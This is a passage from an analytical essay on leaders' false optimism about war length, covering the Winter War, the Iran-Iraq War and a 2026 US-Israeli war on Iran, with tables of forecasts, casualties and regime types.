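| Stage | Distance in the centre | Planned pace per day | Days, including rest |
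|---|---|---|---|
| First | 70 km | 14 km | 7 |
| Second | 65 km | 25 km | 5–6 |
| Third, to the coast | 90 km | 30 km | 4 |
| Reserve | – | – | 3 |

The Soviet plan required the army to double its pace as it moved further from its supplies, along a few forest roads in December. Armies that meet resistance usually slow down as they advance, so the timetable made sense only if the Finns stopped fighting after the first week. Kolesnikov adds that on 1 December the security chief, Lavrenty Beria, ordered camps to prepare for 26,500 Finnish prisoners, but the Red Army captured about a thousand.

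### Shaposhnikov's plan and Meretskov's

Boris Shaposhnikov, the chief of the General Staff, had proposed a much slower attack, in which the army would mass its best units on the Karelian Isthmus, bring up heavy artillery and supplies, and break through on a narrow front. According to *the soviets plan for the winter war*, a page on the history website Finland at War, the defence commissar, Kliment Voroshilov, approved the plan, but Stalin mocked it and said that a few shots over the Finns' heads would bring them into line. The wording may not be exact, but it explains why he disliked the plan, since a long build-up would waste time if the Finns were not going to fight.

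Stalin put Meretskov in charge of the attack, which he spread over a border of more than 1,300 kilometres. His plan of 29 October, summarised in the document collection *Finland in the Soviet foreign policy 1939—1940*, assigned 141 battalions, about 1,550 guns, 989 tanks and 1,581 aircraft to the invasion. About 450,000 men crossed the border on the first day. Estimates of Soviet strength during the war range from 425,000 to 760,000 men and from about 2,500 to 6,500 tanks. Finland had 300,000 to 340,000 soldiers, 32 tanks and 114 aircraft.

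Meretskov had reported that lakes, swamps and forest would make it difficult to use his forces properly, but he deployed them as if they would not. Stalin's recent purge of the army may help to explain this. It had removed more than 36,000 officers, including three of the five marshals, and often replaced them with less competent and more obedient men. But Shaposhnikov still told Stalin that Finland would be hard to beat. He kept his post, and Stalin returned to Shaposhnikov's plan within a month of the invasion. A failure to bring Stalin bad news therefore does not fully explain the error of 1939.

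### From class analysis to a military estimate

Soviet leaders expected Finnish workers not to fight for their employers. They had some reason to, since socialist Reds and conservative Whites had fought a civil war in Finland in 1918, and communism was still popular among Finnish workers and the rural poor. But *The Finnish Communists and the Winter War* (Rentola, 1998) describes how both countries had changed since 1937. In Finland, the Social Democrats had entered government with the farmers' party and begun social reforms. In the Soviet Union, the terror had killed most of the Finnish communists' exiled leaders and cut off letters to Finland. Many Finnish communists had friends or relatives across the border and knew that something terrible was happening there.

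The terror also left Moscow with few people who could have noticed the change. The Soviet intelligence chiefs in Helsinki had been called home and shot, and their posts stayed empty until three weeks before the war. The leading expert on Finland still alive was Otto Kuusinen, a Finnish exile and a secretary of the Comintern, Moscow's organisation of foreign communist parties. His wife and son were in Soviet camps. In the summer of 1939 he saw no sign of revolution in Finland, but that autumn, after Stalin changed the party line, he wrote of tens of thousands of proletarians ready to form "an efficient elite strike force".

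Reports from abroad supported him. In October Arvo Tuominen, the Finnish party's general secretary, wrote from Stockholm that the mobilised soldiers were discontented and running away. Rentola thinks Tuominen was bluffing, in the hope that the two governments would reach a deal and nobody would test his claims. In November a Soviet diplomat in Helsinki reported that reservists were grumbling, discipline was slipping and people were not buying war bonds. In the same report he said that all the ruling circles, including the Social Democrats, were urging armed resistance, and a month earlier he had called the public very anti-Soviet. Like the FSB's surveys in 2022, the diplomat's reports could have supported a gloomier forecast, but nobody wanted one.

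Finnish police records suggest otherwise. After arresting 272 leading communists in October, the police were surprised to find no organised effort to hinder the government. One of those arrested, who had trained as an officer in the Red Army, said he would willingly take up a rifle for Finland. People under arrest have reason to sound loyal, but the record of wartime arrests is stronger evidence. The police did not arrest a single civilian for trying to obstruct the Finnish war effort during the Winter War, whereas in 1941, when Finland fought beside Nazi Germany, they arrested hundreds of communists for sabotage and similar acts.

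### The government at Terijoki

On 1 December Soviet radio announced that Finnish left-wing forces and rebel soldiers had formed a new government under Kuusinen at Terijoki, a village just inside Finland. The new government signed a treaty of friendship with Moscow the next day. Stalin had summoned Tuominen, probably to give him a leading part in the scheme, but Tuominen pleaded ill health and stayed in Stockholm. The Comintern could find only five Finns to serve as ministers, one of them already retired.

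Kuusinen himself had warned against this in 1919, when he told Finnish communists that arriving with a foreign army of 50,000 or 100,000 men would be an imperialist war and not a revolution. Rentola argues that the puppet government backfired because the Finns now thought they were fighting for their independence, and no longer over a border or a naval base. It also left Moscow with no one to negotiate with, since Moscow recognised no other government of Finland.

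### How Stalin changed course

In December the Finns stopped the main attack on the Karelian Isthmus at a belt of trenches and bunkers that became known as the Mannerheim Line, after their commander, Marshal Carl Gustaf Mannerheim. Further north they used the forest to split up the Soviet columns. Within two weeks one division of the Ninth Army had lost a third of its men. Lev Mekhlis, the army's political chief, had expected workers and peasants to greet him with flowers, but he barely escaped with his life. In a 2023 interview, *Finland's Winter War of 1939 with Kimmo Rentola*, Rentola told Moore that Stalin learned of the disaster there only from translations of Finnish military news.

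On 28 December, the twenty-ninth day of the war, the Soviet high command, or Stavka, told officers to stop rushing forward, to attack in companies and battalions, and to have about three times as many men at the front as the Finns (Stavka, 1939). Infantry had to wait until artillery had destroyed the bunkers ahead of them. Commanders were also to explain to new troops that this was "a serious war", unlike the campaign in Poland that autumn. The directive, signed by Voroshilov, Stalin and Shaposhnikov, reminded commanders of the war of 1808–09, a precedent available to Soviet planners before the invasion, in which the Finns had lured Russian units into the interior and surrounded them.

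General Semyon Timoshenko took command on condition that he could carry out Shaposhnikov's plan for a concentrated attack on the isthmus, and he spent January preparing it. Meanwhile, the Finnish writer Hella Wuolijoki met a Soviet intelligence officer in Stockholm with her foreign minister's permission. On 29 January Moscow agreed to deal with the government in Helsinki, which ended Kuusinen's government. Timoshenko attacked on 11 February and broke through the Finnish line. According to Lähteenmäki (2014), in *Peace negotiations on focus*, a Finnish delegation left for Moscow on 6 March, while the armies were still fighting. The two sides signed a treaty on the night of 12 March. Finland gave up about 9% of its territory, including Vyborg. This was more than Stalin had asked for in the autumn, but Finland kept its independence and its elected government.

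On 29 March, Molotov (1940) gave the Soviet parliament casualty figures that put Finnish losses above Soviet losses. Historians now give very different figures.

| | Soviet dead | Finnish dead |
|---|---|---|
| Molotov, March 1940 | 48,745 | at least 60,000 |
| Later estimates, including the missing | 126,875–167,976 | about 25,900 |

According to later figures, between five and six and a half Soviet soldiers died or went missing for every Finn who did. Spencer's Oxford thesis, *Stalinism and the Soviet-Finnish War of 1939-40* (2015), quotes an official report about Leningraders who did not believe Molotov and put the number of Red Army victims at about a million.

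### The Red Army's review

From 14 to 17 April 1940 Stalin met his commanders in the Kremlin to discuss what had gone wrong. The discussion was more candid than his regime usually allowed. Semenov admitted that the army had not studied Finland properly. Oborin, an artillery chief, complained that there had been no secret intelligence about a country within easy reach, and that much blood had been shed for lack of it. Stalin replied that three or four tourists could have gathered it.

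The criticism did not extend to the decision to attack. According to the extracts in *Stalin's reaction to losing the Winter War*, Stalin told the meeting that the war had been unavoidable, that he had been right not to delay it, and that spreading the troops along the whole border had been correct. He also complained that the easy campaign in Poland had spoiled the army. In his closing remarks he claimed that the Red Army had defeated the Finns' "European teachers" and destroyed their equipment and tactics. Spencer shows that Leningrad officials had held their own review earlier in April, without Stalin, and spent it praising the army.

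The Soviet Union acted on the military lessons. Stalin replaced Voroshilov with Timoshenko as defence commissar, and Time reported that army commanders now had full authority, which reduced the power of the political commissars who had supervised them. But Hitler judged the Red Army largely by its failures in December, which encouraged him to think he could defeat the Soviet Union quickly.

### Why Stalin could stop

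Stalin's regime was at least as ideological and as personal as Putin's, and its forecast was wrong for similar reasons. Ideology and personal rule may explain why a dictator expects a short war, but they cannot by themselves explain why he is still fighting years later. In his interview, Rentola attributed the difference between the two leaders to Stalin's ability to change his mind quickly and stop without fearing rivals in Moscow. History Today's *‘How Finland Survived Stalin’ by Kimmo Rentola review* repeats a story that Stalin told the British minister Anthony Eden that Hitler did not know when to stop but that he did. But Putin had no obvious rival in spring 2022 either, and he too cut his demands within weeks, though he raised them again that September.

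Stalin had more modest aims to fall back on. Historians disagree about whether he meant to conquer Finland. Some point to Kuusinen's government and the planned advance on Helsinki, while others, such as Stephen Kotkin, point to how often he lowered his demands in the autumn talks. He probably wanted a new border at first and a change of government once he had decided to fight. When he failed to change the government, he could settle for the border. He dropped Kuusinen without public explanation, and Spencer found that Leningraders wrote to their newspaper to ask what had become of him.

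Foreign support also helped to shorten this war, whereas it helped to prolong the one in Ukraine. Britain and France were planning to send troops to Finland and bomb the oil fields at Baku, and Rentola thinks this forced Stalin to make peace. Stalin later accused his intelligence services of reporting attacks that never came, so he may have been responding to an exaggerated danger. Only volunteers and limited supplies reached the Finns, partly because Sweden and Norway wanted to stay neutral, and this was not enough to let Finland fight on. Western governments sent Ukraine weapons for years but ruled out sending troops to fight, which made it easier for both sides to continue.

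The Finns were also running out of men and ammunition. They had started the war with stocks of shells, cartridges and fuel that would last between 19 and 60 days. By March most estimates were that the army could hold the isthmus for a few more weeks, and Mannerheim urged the government to settle while it still had an army to bargain with. The dates suggest that exhaustion explains only Finland's decision to make peace. Moscow agreed to talk on 29 January, before its breakthrough, so fear of the Allies and its losses in December better explain its change of mind. The breakthrough then persuaded the Finns to accept terms they would have refused in January. By then each side had learned from the fighting what it had got wrong about the other, as the principle of convergence predicts.

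Finland and the Soviet Union did not solve the commitment problem. Finland signed without a foreign guarantee, which Ukraine would not do in 2022. In the earlier Istanbul example, Ukraine would sign only if it thought Russia was at least 55% likely to keep its word. If fighting on had been worth only 0.1 to Ukraine instead of 0.35, a 9% chance would have been enough. Finland in March 1940 was much closer to the second case, so it could accept a treaty it did not trust.

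Finland had good reason to distrust Moscow. Mannerheim had favoured concessions in the autumn, and Finland would have lost less land by making them than it lost in the war. But the Baltic states made such concessions in 1939, and the Soviet Union annexed them the following summer. Rentola says that Moscow was also planning a new attack on Finland in 1940, but that Hitler's opposition dissuaded Stalin. In June 1941 Finland joined the German invasion of the Soviet Union to take back the land it had lost.

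## Iraq's attack on Iran in 1980

Saddam Hussein also expected to win quickly when Iraq invaded Iran on 22 September 1980. Ra'ad Hamdani, who commanded a reconnaissance battalion in the invasion and later a Republican Guard corps, told Woods, Murray and colleagues (2009) in interviews for *Saddam's War* that Iraq's leaders expected no more than eight weeks of fighting. The war lasted until August 1988, about fifty times as long as they expected.

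Saddam recorded many of his meetings, and American forces captured the recordings after invading Iraq in 2003, so historians can follow what he and his advisers said to each other days before the attack. Williamson Murray and Kevin Woods drew on some 600,000 captured documents for their 2014 history of the war, according to *The Iran-Iraq War*, a review in the CIA's journal.

### What Saddam expected

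The two countries had long disputed the Shatt al-Arab, the river that forms the southern end of their border. In 1975 Iraq accepted a boundary along the main channel, and in return the Shah of Iran stopped arming Kurdish rebels in Iraq. In 1979 a revolution overthrew the Shah and brought the cleric Ruhollah Khomeini to power, and Saddam became president of Iraq.

On 16 September 1980 Saddam met leaders of the ruling Ba'ath party, a meeting transcribed in the Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam Hussein and His Advisers Discussing Iraq's Decision to Go to War* (1980). Iraqi troops had by then taken about 250 square kilometres of disputed borderland, and Saddam wanted the whole river next. He said Iraq had to force Iran to say yes "so we can get done quickly with this matter". He said he did not want a full-scale war, though he believed his army could reach the heartland of Iran.

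Hamdani described a more ambitious plan. Iraqi divisions would advance only 10 to 20 kilometres, forcing Khomeini to send his militias from Tehran to the border. Opponents around Mehdi Bazargan, the revolution's first prime minister, could then take the capital. Nobody at the meeting of 16 September mentioned this plan. Saddam may have kept it from the party leaders, or Hamdani, who was only a major in 1980, may have been repeating a later explanation. Bharadvaj and Woods (2022) accept in *When Strongmen Invade, They Bring Their Pathologies With Them* that Saddam thought he could destroy the Islamic Republic, and write that he expected to win in a few days.

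Under either version, Iraq could win quickly only if politicians in Tehran gave in or fell, and its army had no operation that would force either outcome. An Iraqi general quoted by Bharadvaj and Woods said that nine divisions advanced along nine roads, with no main line of attack, and were "weak everywhere". Hamdani thought the only sensible course was to seize the mountain passes that Iranian reinforcements would have to use, but Saddam would have had reason to do that only if he had expected a long war.

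### Where the estimate came from

Iraqi military intelligence had good evidence that Iran's army was weak. *General Military Intelligence Directorate Report Assessing Political, Military, and Economic Conditions* (1980), a survey of the first half of that year in the Wilson Center Digital Archive, put Iranian army units at 50 to 60% of full strength at best and estimated that 30 to 40% of the fighter aircraft could fly. Committees made up mostly of clergymen ran the units, and officers feared dismissal. Six men had headed the general staff in sixteen months. The directorate concluded that Iran could neither launch a large offensive against Iraq nor "defend itself on a large scale".

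The directorate was much more cautious about the regime. It described a bitter struggle between President Abolhassan Banisadr and the clerical party, and expected it to worsen. But it foresaw dangerous national divisions if Khomeini left the scene, which it thought might happen in one or two years. It also expected no broad clashes soon between the government and the People's Mujahedin, which it considered the most dangerous opposition group. Its conclusions included no estimate of how Iranians would react to an invasion.

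It also listed among the signs of disorder a coup that Iranian officers had planned for 24 May. The Iranian command had uncovered and announced the plot, which could have suggested that the regime was good at catching its enemies.

Exiles were more encouraging. Saddam mentioned at the September meeting that Iraq had been in contact with the Iranian opposition. According to the CIA's *Paper Prepared in the Central Intelligence Agency*, one exile, General Gholam Ali Oveissi, was telling people in August 1980 that Iran was unravelling so fast that the radical left would probably control it unless somebody acted within six months. Like the former Ukrainian ministers in Moscow, he had an interest in persuading a foreign government to act. American analysts had less at stake. In the CIA's *Iran* (1980), a paper on unrest among Iranian officers that used information up to 3 September, they judged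 a successful coup unlikely at that point.

Saddam also concluded from the border fighting that Iran's army would not fight for Khomeini. He told the party leaders that Iranian soldiers had abandoned working tanks and left ammunition in its boxes. But his intelligence directorate had reported that about 40% of Iran's forces were fighting Kurdish rebels, and that border police and parts of two armoured divisions were facing Iraq. The troops at the border posts were therefore a poor sample of the army Iraq would meet if it invaded.

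Iran's weakness alone cannot explain why Saddam attacked when he did. Nelson (2018), in *Revolution and War*, describes two motives that scholars ascribe to him: territorial and political gain, and the wish to stop Iran from spreading revolution to Iraq. The political scientist Gregory Gause, cited in the Wilson Quarterly's *The Devil Made Him Do It*, points out that Iraq did not exploit the Shah's troubles from 1977 or the collapse of the Iranian officer corps in 1979. It went to war only after Iran's new leaders had encouraged Iraqi Shias to revolt. If Gause is right, Saddam acted partly out of fear, and his belief that the war would be short made the danger seem easy to remove.

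### What his advisers told him

Saddam heard warnings that the war could be long. At the September meeting Shibli al-Aisamy, a senior party figure, asked what Iraq had done to keep it short, because a long war would drain the country's resources. Ali Abu Hassan, another participant, said that taking the river might lead to full-scale war. He also said that the Soviet Union, Iraq's main arms supplier, would not provide ammunition for long, and that Khomeini would rather die than compromise, so the matter "will not be determined quickly".

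Six days before he invaded Iran, Saddam told both men that they were correct. He argued that al-Aisamy's fear of a long war was a reason to hit Iran harder, so that it would give in sooner. He told Abu Hassan that Khomeini's officials no longer obeyed him. Saddam even saw that a war might unite the Iranians, and said that Iraq must try hard not to give them the opportunity.

Neither critic proposed calling off the attack, and they spoke too late to have much effect. According to Hamdani, party leaders had decided on war on 6 July and told the military the next day. The warnings came from politicians, and Abu Hassan said he was no military expert. When Saddam asked his defence minister, Adnan Khairallah, what would stop Iraq from taking the Iranian town of Qasr-e-Shirin, Khairallah answered, "Nothing." Khairallah was Saddam's brother-in-law, and Saddam had promoted him from colonel.

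Lower-ranking officers also had trouble reporting bad news. In October 1980 Hamdani inspected several divisions and reported that they were sending out too few patrols. His corps commander told him to stop complaining because he was ruining morale.

### An army built to prevent coups

Saddam had reason to fear his own officers, since the Ba'ath party had taken power in a coup. Political scientists use the term coup-proofing for measures that make it harder for soldiers to overthrow a government, such as having rival forces watch each other. Jonathan Powell (2017) reviewed earlier studies and found that these measures reduce the risk of coups but substantially weaken a state's military capacity.

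Caitlin Talmadge, in *The Dictator's Army*, explains the weakness through four things that a threatened ruler controls:

- **Promotion.** He rewards loyalty over skill. Saddam made some lieutenant colonels major generals and gave them divisions, although they had never led a battalion or a brigade.
- **Training.** He limits large exercises, because troops who practise moving together can also move on the capital.
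- **Command.** He keeps decisions in the palace. Saddam went as far as to prescribe the size of individual trenches.
- **Information.** He discourages officers from sharing what they know with each other or disagreeing with him.

Each of these made a quick victory less likely. Bharadvaj and Woods write that some Iraqi airmen thought they were preparing for an exercise until hours before the invasion, so their aircraft carried the wrong bombs and the wrong amount of fuel. Russian soldiers had a similar experience in 2022.

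But coup-proofing explains less about why Iraq failed to win, because Iran's new rulers were doing it too. Thaler (2023) argues that in their first years they worried more about coups than about foreign enemies, and that they survived only because the invading Iraqis hesitated. A bolder attack might have worked, even though Iraq's army was badly led.

Personal rule does not permanently determine how well an army fights. Iraq fought much better late in the war, still under Saddam. Talmadge (2013), in *The Puzzle of Personalist Performance*, argues that he let his generals fight properly once losing to Iran seemed more dangerous to him than they did.

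### Why the war lasted eight years

Within a week of the invasion, Saddam offered to stop fighting if Iran accepted Iraq's rights to the river. The United Nations Security Council called for an end to the fighting but did not ask Iraq to withdraw. Iran refused to negotiate while Iraqi troops were on its territory.

By then Iraq was already in difficulty. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Saddam and Senior Iraqi Officials Discussing the Conflict with Iran* (1981), which is catalogued a year too late, begins with a meeting on 1 October 1980. Iraqi troops had reached the Karun river at Khorramshahr, a port city in south-western Iran, but had failed to cross it. Khairallah complained that for twelve days he had been telling the army to bridge the river and nobody had listened. When an officer remarked that they were running out of time, Saddam agreed. When he heard about two air raids that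 day on refineries near Basra, he said, "This is Israel." Israel did bomb an Iraqi reactor the following June, so his suspicion was not absurd, but it also let him avoid concluding that Iran's air force was stronger than he had thought.

In a conversation in the same file, Khairallah said that the army had used 15% of its shells for one type of heavy gun in twenty days. At that rate the stock would have lasted a little over four months, more than enough for an eight-week war.

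The invasion strengthened the Iranian regime, which Saddam had hoped to weaken. He had expected the Arabs of south-western Iran to welcome his troops, and ordered attacks on their cities partly to start a rebellion, but the street fighting turned the inhabitants against Iraq. Iranians rallied to their government, and Khomeini, according to Woods and colleagues, saw the war as a chance to secure the revolution and defeat his rivals at home. Iranian forces also opened sluice gates on a river and flooded 150 Iraqi tanks up to their turrets, much as the Ukrainians later flooded the Irpin valley.

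Iran also had a commitment problem. Saddam had cancelled the 1975 treaty five days before he invaded. In private he told the party leaders that Iraq had signed it only because it was almost out of ammunition, and that Iraq would take the land back whenever it could, even if Iran had done nothing wrong. Iranian leaders did not hear this, but they had seen him cancel the treaty. Any new agreement would have depended on Iraq staying weak or having a different ruler.

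In the spring of 1982 Iran drove the Iraqis out of most of the territory they held and recaptured Khorramshahr. Saddam withdrew most of his remaining troops and offered peace. Khomeini's government demanded Saddam's removal from power, and in July its army crossed into Iraq and attacked towards Basra. According to a CSIS study of the war, Iran was encouraged because its forces had broken some of Iraq's best units, Iraq was running short of money, and there were minor signs of unrest in the Shia cities of southern Iraq. After coup attempts and near civil war in Tehran, nobody close to Khomeini could feel safe recommending moderation.

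Historians still argue about how far zeal, rather than a search for security, drove Iran's decision to invade Iraq, partly because the evidence rests heavily on memoirs by Iranian leaders. Iran repeated Saddam's mistake. He had counted on Iranian Arabs to side with Iraq, and Iran hoped that Iraqi Shias would side with it. But most of the many Shias in Iraq's army fought for Iraq.

The principle of convergence holds that fighting brings two sides' estimates together, but for years this did not happen in the Iran-Iraq War. Iran's victories should have lowered both sides' estimates of Iraq's chances. Suppose Iraq's estimate fell from 80% to 40% and Iran's fell from 50% to 10%. They would still disagree by 30 points, but Iran would now be the optimistic side.

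Iraq survived on foreign support and credit. According to the Modern War Institute's *Not Just Desert Storm and the Yom Kippur War*, Saddam avoided a general call-up. Until 1985 he drafted about 30,000 of the 135,000 men in each year's age group, and after that about 70,000. Iran kept attacking despite enormous losses. Woods and colleagues think Khomeini believed until almost the end that religious fervour would win the war. Khomeini accepted a ceasefire in 1988, after a series of heavy defeats, and neither country had achieved its main aims.

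### Do personalist rulers start and lose more wars?

Saddam, Stalin and Putin all ruled personalist regimes, but three hand-picked cases cannot show that such regimes are unusually prone to these mistakes. The political scientist Jessica Weeks compared many more cases in her article *Strongmen and Straw Men* (2012) and her book *Dictators at War and Peace* (2014). She divided dictatorships by whether insiders could punish the leader and by whether the regime was civilian or military.

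| | Insiders can punish the leader | Nobody can |
|---|---|---|
| **Civilian regime** | "Machine", such as China after Mao | "Boss", such as Saddam |
| **Military regime** | "Junta", such as Argentina in 1982 | "Strongman", such as Idi Amin in Uganda |

She classified each regime using country specialists' answers to questions such as whether high office depended on the leader's favour and whether he personally controlled the security forces. She then estimated how likely one state was to start a military dispute with another in each year from 1946 to 1999, allowing for factors such as relative power. Machines were no more likely to start disputes than democracies were, while the other three types were more likely to. In the book she also found that personalist regimes lost more of their wars than other regimes, and that their leaders were more likely to keep power after losing. Saddam stayed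 in power after both this war and his defeat in Kuwait in 1991.

The result on disputes rests on far more evidence than the result on defeats, which are rare, but disputes include threats and border incidents that never come close to war. If personalist rulers had fought twenty wars and lost ten, their true rate of defeat could plausibly lie anywhere between 30 and 70%. The classification may also be circular, because specialists who know that a ruler led his country into a disastrous war may be more likely to say that nobody could restrain him. Dangerous surroundings could make a state both more warlike and more willing to accept one-man rule.

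Even if the pattern is real, a count of defeats cannot show whether a ruler chose bad wars or his army fought badly, and it does not measure how long he expected to fight. Weeks's theory is mainly about the decision to go to war, while Talmadge's is about how well armies fight. Saddam's war fits both theories, but Iraq fought better later in the war, which is hard to explain if regime type is a fixed handicap.

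### What the recordings cannot settle

Without the transcript of 16 September, historians would probably have assumed that nobody dared to tell Saddam the war might be long. People now make the same assumption about Putin. The only comparable Russian meeting the public has seen is the televised one of 21 February 2022, where officials knew the country was watching. Somebody may have warned Putin in private, and he may have agreed and gone ahead anyway, as Saddam did.

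Records can also rule out explanations that seem reasonable from outside. The Washington Institute's *Captured Documents* gives an example from the 1991 Gulf War. In a meeting that January, the head of Iraq's weapons programmes told Saddam that all the chemical and biological weapons were ready, which counts against technical trouble as the reason Iraq did not use chemical weapons against the American-led coalition.

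Even so, the Iraqi recordings leave large gaps. They do not show what frightened men chose not to say, and the evidence for the plan to bring down Khomeini comes largely from the later testimony of officers such as Hamdani. *Project 1946* (Woods, Murray and colleagues, 2010), based on interviews with five Iraqi generals, warns that such witnesses remember selectively. It notes that German generals used similar interviews after 1945 to distance themselves from the regime they had served. Iraqi generals likewise have reason to blame Saddam for plans they helped to carry out. A reviewer for MERIP, a research organisation on the Middle East, objected that Murray and Woods's history describes the war only from the presidential office. Iran has released little comparable material, so historians know much more about Saddam's false optimism than about Khomeini's.

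Scholars obtained Saddam's records only because a foreign army captured Baghdad, fifteen years after the war with Iran ended. Russia's archives are unlikely to open that way.

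## The American and Israeli war on Iran in 2026

Elected leaders can also misjudge how long a war will last, so dictatorship may not fully explain the errors of Saddam, Stalin and Putin, who all ruled without free elections or a free press. On 28 February 2026, President Trump and the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, both elected, attacked Iran and predicted that the war would last weeks. On 5 December, forty weeks later, American and Iranian forces were still exchanging fire around the Strait of Hormuz, the narrow exit from the Persian Gulf.

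### What the leaders forecast

Trump gave no end date when he announced the war, but he offered several estimates in the following days. Good Morning America (2026) listed them, and Sherman (2026) compiled a dated timeline for the fact-checking site PolitiFact. Kevin Hassett, Trump's economic adviser, said the Pentagon expected the war to last up to six weeks (Judson, 2026).

| Date (2026) | Speaker | Forecast |
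|---|---|---|
| 28 February | Trump | Bombing through the week, or as long as necessary |
| 1 March | Trump | About four weeks, or four to five |
| 2 March | Pete Hegseth, defence secretary | Perhaps two weeks, four or six |
| 6 March | Trump | No time limits |
| 15 March | Hassett, for the Pentagon | Up to six weeks |
| 31 March | Trump | Two or three more weeks |

Netanyahu was vaguer. He said the war would take some time, according to The Nation Thailand's *Trump and Netanyahu reveal a timeframe to end the Iran war* (2026). IBTimes UK's *How Long Will the US-Israel War on Iran Last* summed up both leaders' position as weeks, not years.

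Most of these forecasts were hedged. On 2 March Trump said that the United States could go on "far longer" than five weeks, and on 10 March Hegseth denied that the Pentagon had ever said how long the war would take. Almost any outcome would fit at least one of these statements. But Trump repeatedly gave a figure of about a month, and he soon said that the war was ahead of schedule. On 11 March he told a rally that the United States had won in the first hour.

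The forecast of the bombing campaign's length was fairly accurate. A ceasefire stopped the bombing on 8 April, after 39 days, within the six weeks the Pentagon had forecast. It also came sooner than Trump had suggested on 31 March, when he told reporters that American forces would be "leaving very soon" (Al-Monitor, 2026). On 20 April he complained that Democrats accused him of promising to defeat Iran in six weeks, and said that in military terms it had taken far less time.

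The forecast of what the bombing would achieve was much worse. On the first day Trump said the purpose was regime change, and he and Netanyahu called on Iranians to overthrow their government. Two days later Hegseth described a narrower mission: "destroy the missile threat, destroy the navy, no nukes." An air force can sink a navy on schedule, but it cannot control whether Iranians then rise against their rulers.

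### What American intelligence had said

About a week before the attack, the National Intelligence Council, which writes joint assessments for the American intelligence agencies, finished a classified report on what a war might do to Iran's government. According to Fortune (2026), the council concluded that neither limited airstrikes nor a long campaign was likely to bring a new government to power, even if the attackers killed the current leaders. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published a similar account, which three people familiar with the report confirmed.

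The first strikes killed Ali Khamenei, Iran's supreme leader, and several other senior officials. On 8 March Iran named his son Mojtaba as his successor. In the third week analysts still saw little sign of significant defections from the armed forces, so the council's assessment had proved correct.

In 2022 American intelligence agencies had assessed the Russian army closely but had barely examined the Ukrainians' will to fight. In 2026 they correctly judged that the Iranian government would survive the attack. Nobody has shown that they learned this from Ukraine, and they had watched Iran closely since 1979. The president did not act on their assessment of the regime. He could have accepted it and still expected to finish bombing within a month, but he could not reasonably have expected the bombing to change the government. By the definition used for the earlier cases, expecting it to do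 so was false optimism.

Trump also had information from Netanyahu, who had lobbied him for a joint attack on Iran's leadership. Press reports describe the Israeli intelligence that Netanyahu brought him as a decisive factor. Like the Iranian exiles who encouraged Saddam, Netanyahu wanted a stronger party to act. Qatar, which shares the Gulf with Iran, warned that an escalation could severely harm the region.

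In June 2025 Israel fought Iran for twelve days, American aircraft bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and a ceasefire followed. That may also have encouraged Trump to expect a short war, as the easy capture of Crimea encouraged Putin. It was a poor guide for a similar reason. In 2026 the attackers killed Iran's leader and called for a revolution, which gave his successors far more reason to keep fighting.

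### How a campaign of weeks became a war of months

Iran responded within hours by firing missiles and drones at Israel and at Gulf states that host American bases. It also attacked ships in the Strait of Hormuz, through which about a fifth of the world's oil passes, and tanker traffic almost stopped. On 19 March Trump said Iran was close to demolished and added, "The only thing is the strait." The United States began an air campaign to reopen it that day, nearly three weeks into the war. The delay suggests that Washington had no fallback plan ready for a closure, though General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said on 10 March that Iran was not fighting harder than expected.

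Pakistan mediated the April ceasefire, which required Iran to reopen the strait. Talks in Islamabad failed within days, and on 13 April the American navy began blockading Iranian ports. Each side was now obstructing the other's shipping. Steven Cook of the Council on Foreign Relations said that month that Iran's new leaders were no less radical than the old ones, and that Iran had gained leverage over the strait that it lacked before the war.

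In June the United States and Iran agreed to end the war and lift both blockades. Hafezi, Ehab and Pamuk (2026), in *Iran, US agree to halt war and reopen Hormuz*, called the agreement the biggest breakthrough so far, but it left Iran's nuclear programme to later talks. The agreement lasted about three weeks. On 8 July, after Iranian attacks on three merchant ships, the United States bombed some 80 targets, and Iran fired on bases in the region. Trump agreed to keep talking but declared the ceasefire over, according to The Straits Times' *Trump: US agrees to Iran talks, ceasefire over* (2026). The blockade resumed on 14 July. The fighting slowed in August, when Al-Monitor's *Another US-Iran truce, same Hormuz standoff* (2026) counted two major diplomatic efforts since February that had paused the war without settling it. The fighting picked up again in September.

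By November the American strikes were small. On 2 November American forces hit Qeshm, an Iranian island in the Strait of Hormuz, and officials said this was not a return to major combat (Stewart and Holland, 2026, *US carries out 'defensive' strikes on Iran's Qeshm Island, officials say*). Two weeks later American aircraft hit a missile site on the same island (Shahla and Judson, 2026, *U.S. Military Strikes Iranian Missile Site Near Strait of Hormuz*). Iran fired drones and missiles at American positions in Bahrain and Kuwait and kept attacking tankers. In mid-November commercial traffic through the strait was about 65% below its pre-war level. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's security council, had rejected the latest American proposal and demanded war reparations and an end to the blockade.

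The war has killed thousands of people. The Pentagon has acknowledged 23 American military deaths, and in November it told Congress that the war had cost at least $48.3 billion.

The length of this war, like that of the war in Ukraine, depends on how one counts. Counted as one war, it had lasted 280 days by 5 December, about twice the median of 139 days for past wars between states. If the spring ceasefire ended the first of two wars, that war lasted 39 days and Trump was nearly right about its length. But the second war would then have begun on 8 July, and by 5 December it had lasted 150 days, which is also longer than the median.

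### Fast strikes and long wars

Maven, a system built by the American company Palantir, uses AI to help officers find and choose targets. In the opening attack it helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours, according to "How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI" (Newsweek, November 2026). By 28 March the American command had counted over 11,000 targets, an average of nearly 400 a day. Palantir's chief technology officer, who had a commercial interest in the claim, said people would remember the war as the first large operation in which AI played a central part.

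The faster an attacker strikes, the sooner it runs out of targets. Trump told the news site Axios on 11 March that there was "practically nothing left to target" and that the war would end any time he wanted it to. Hegseth had said on 5 March that the timeline was "ours and ours alone to control". Both were right about the bombing, but a war ends only when both sides stop, and Iran could keep the strait dangerous with a small part of its original force.

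One defence analyst calculated that Iran's missile and drone launches had each fallen by 92% by about the eleventh day. Suppose, for illustration, that Iran could at first hit ten of every hundred ships that tried to pass. If bombing removed 92% of that ability, Iran could still hit about one ship in 125. If each hit did $100 million of damage, the expected loss per voyage would be $800,000, not counting the danger to the crew. Even bombing this effective may therefore fail to reopen a sea lane.

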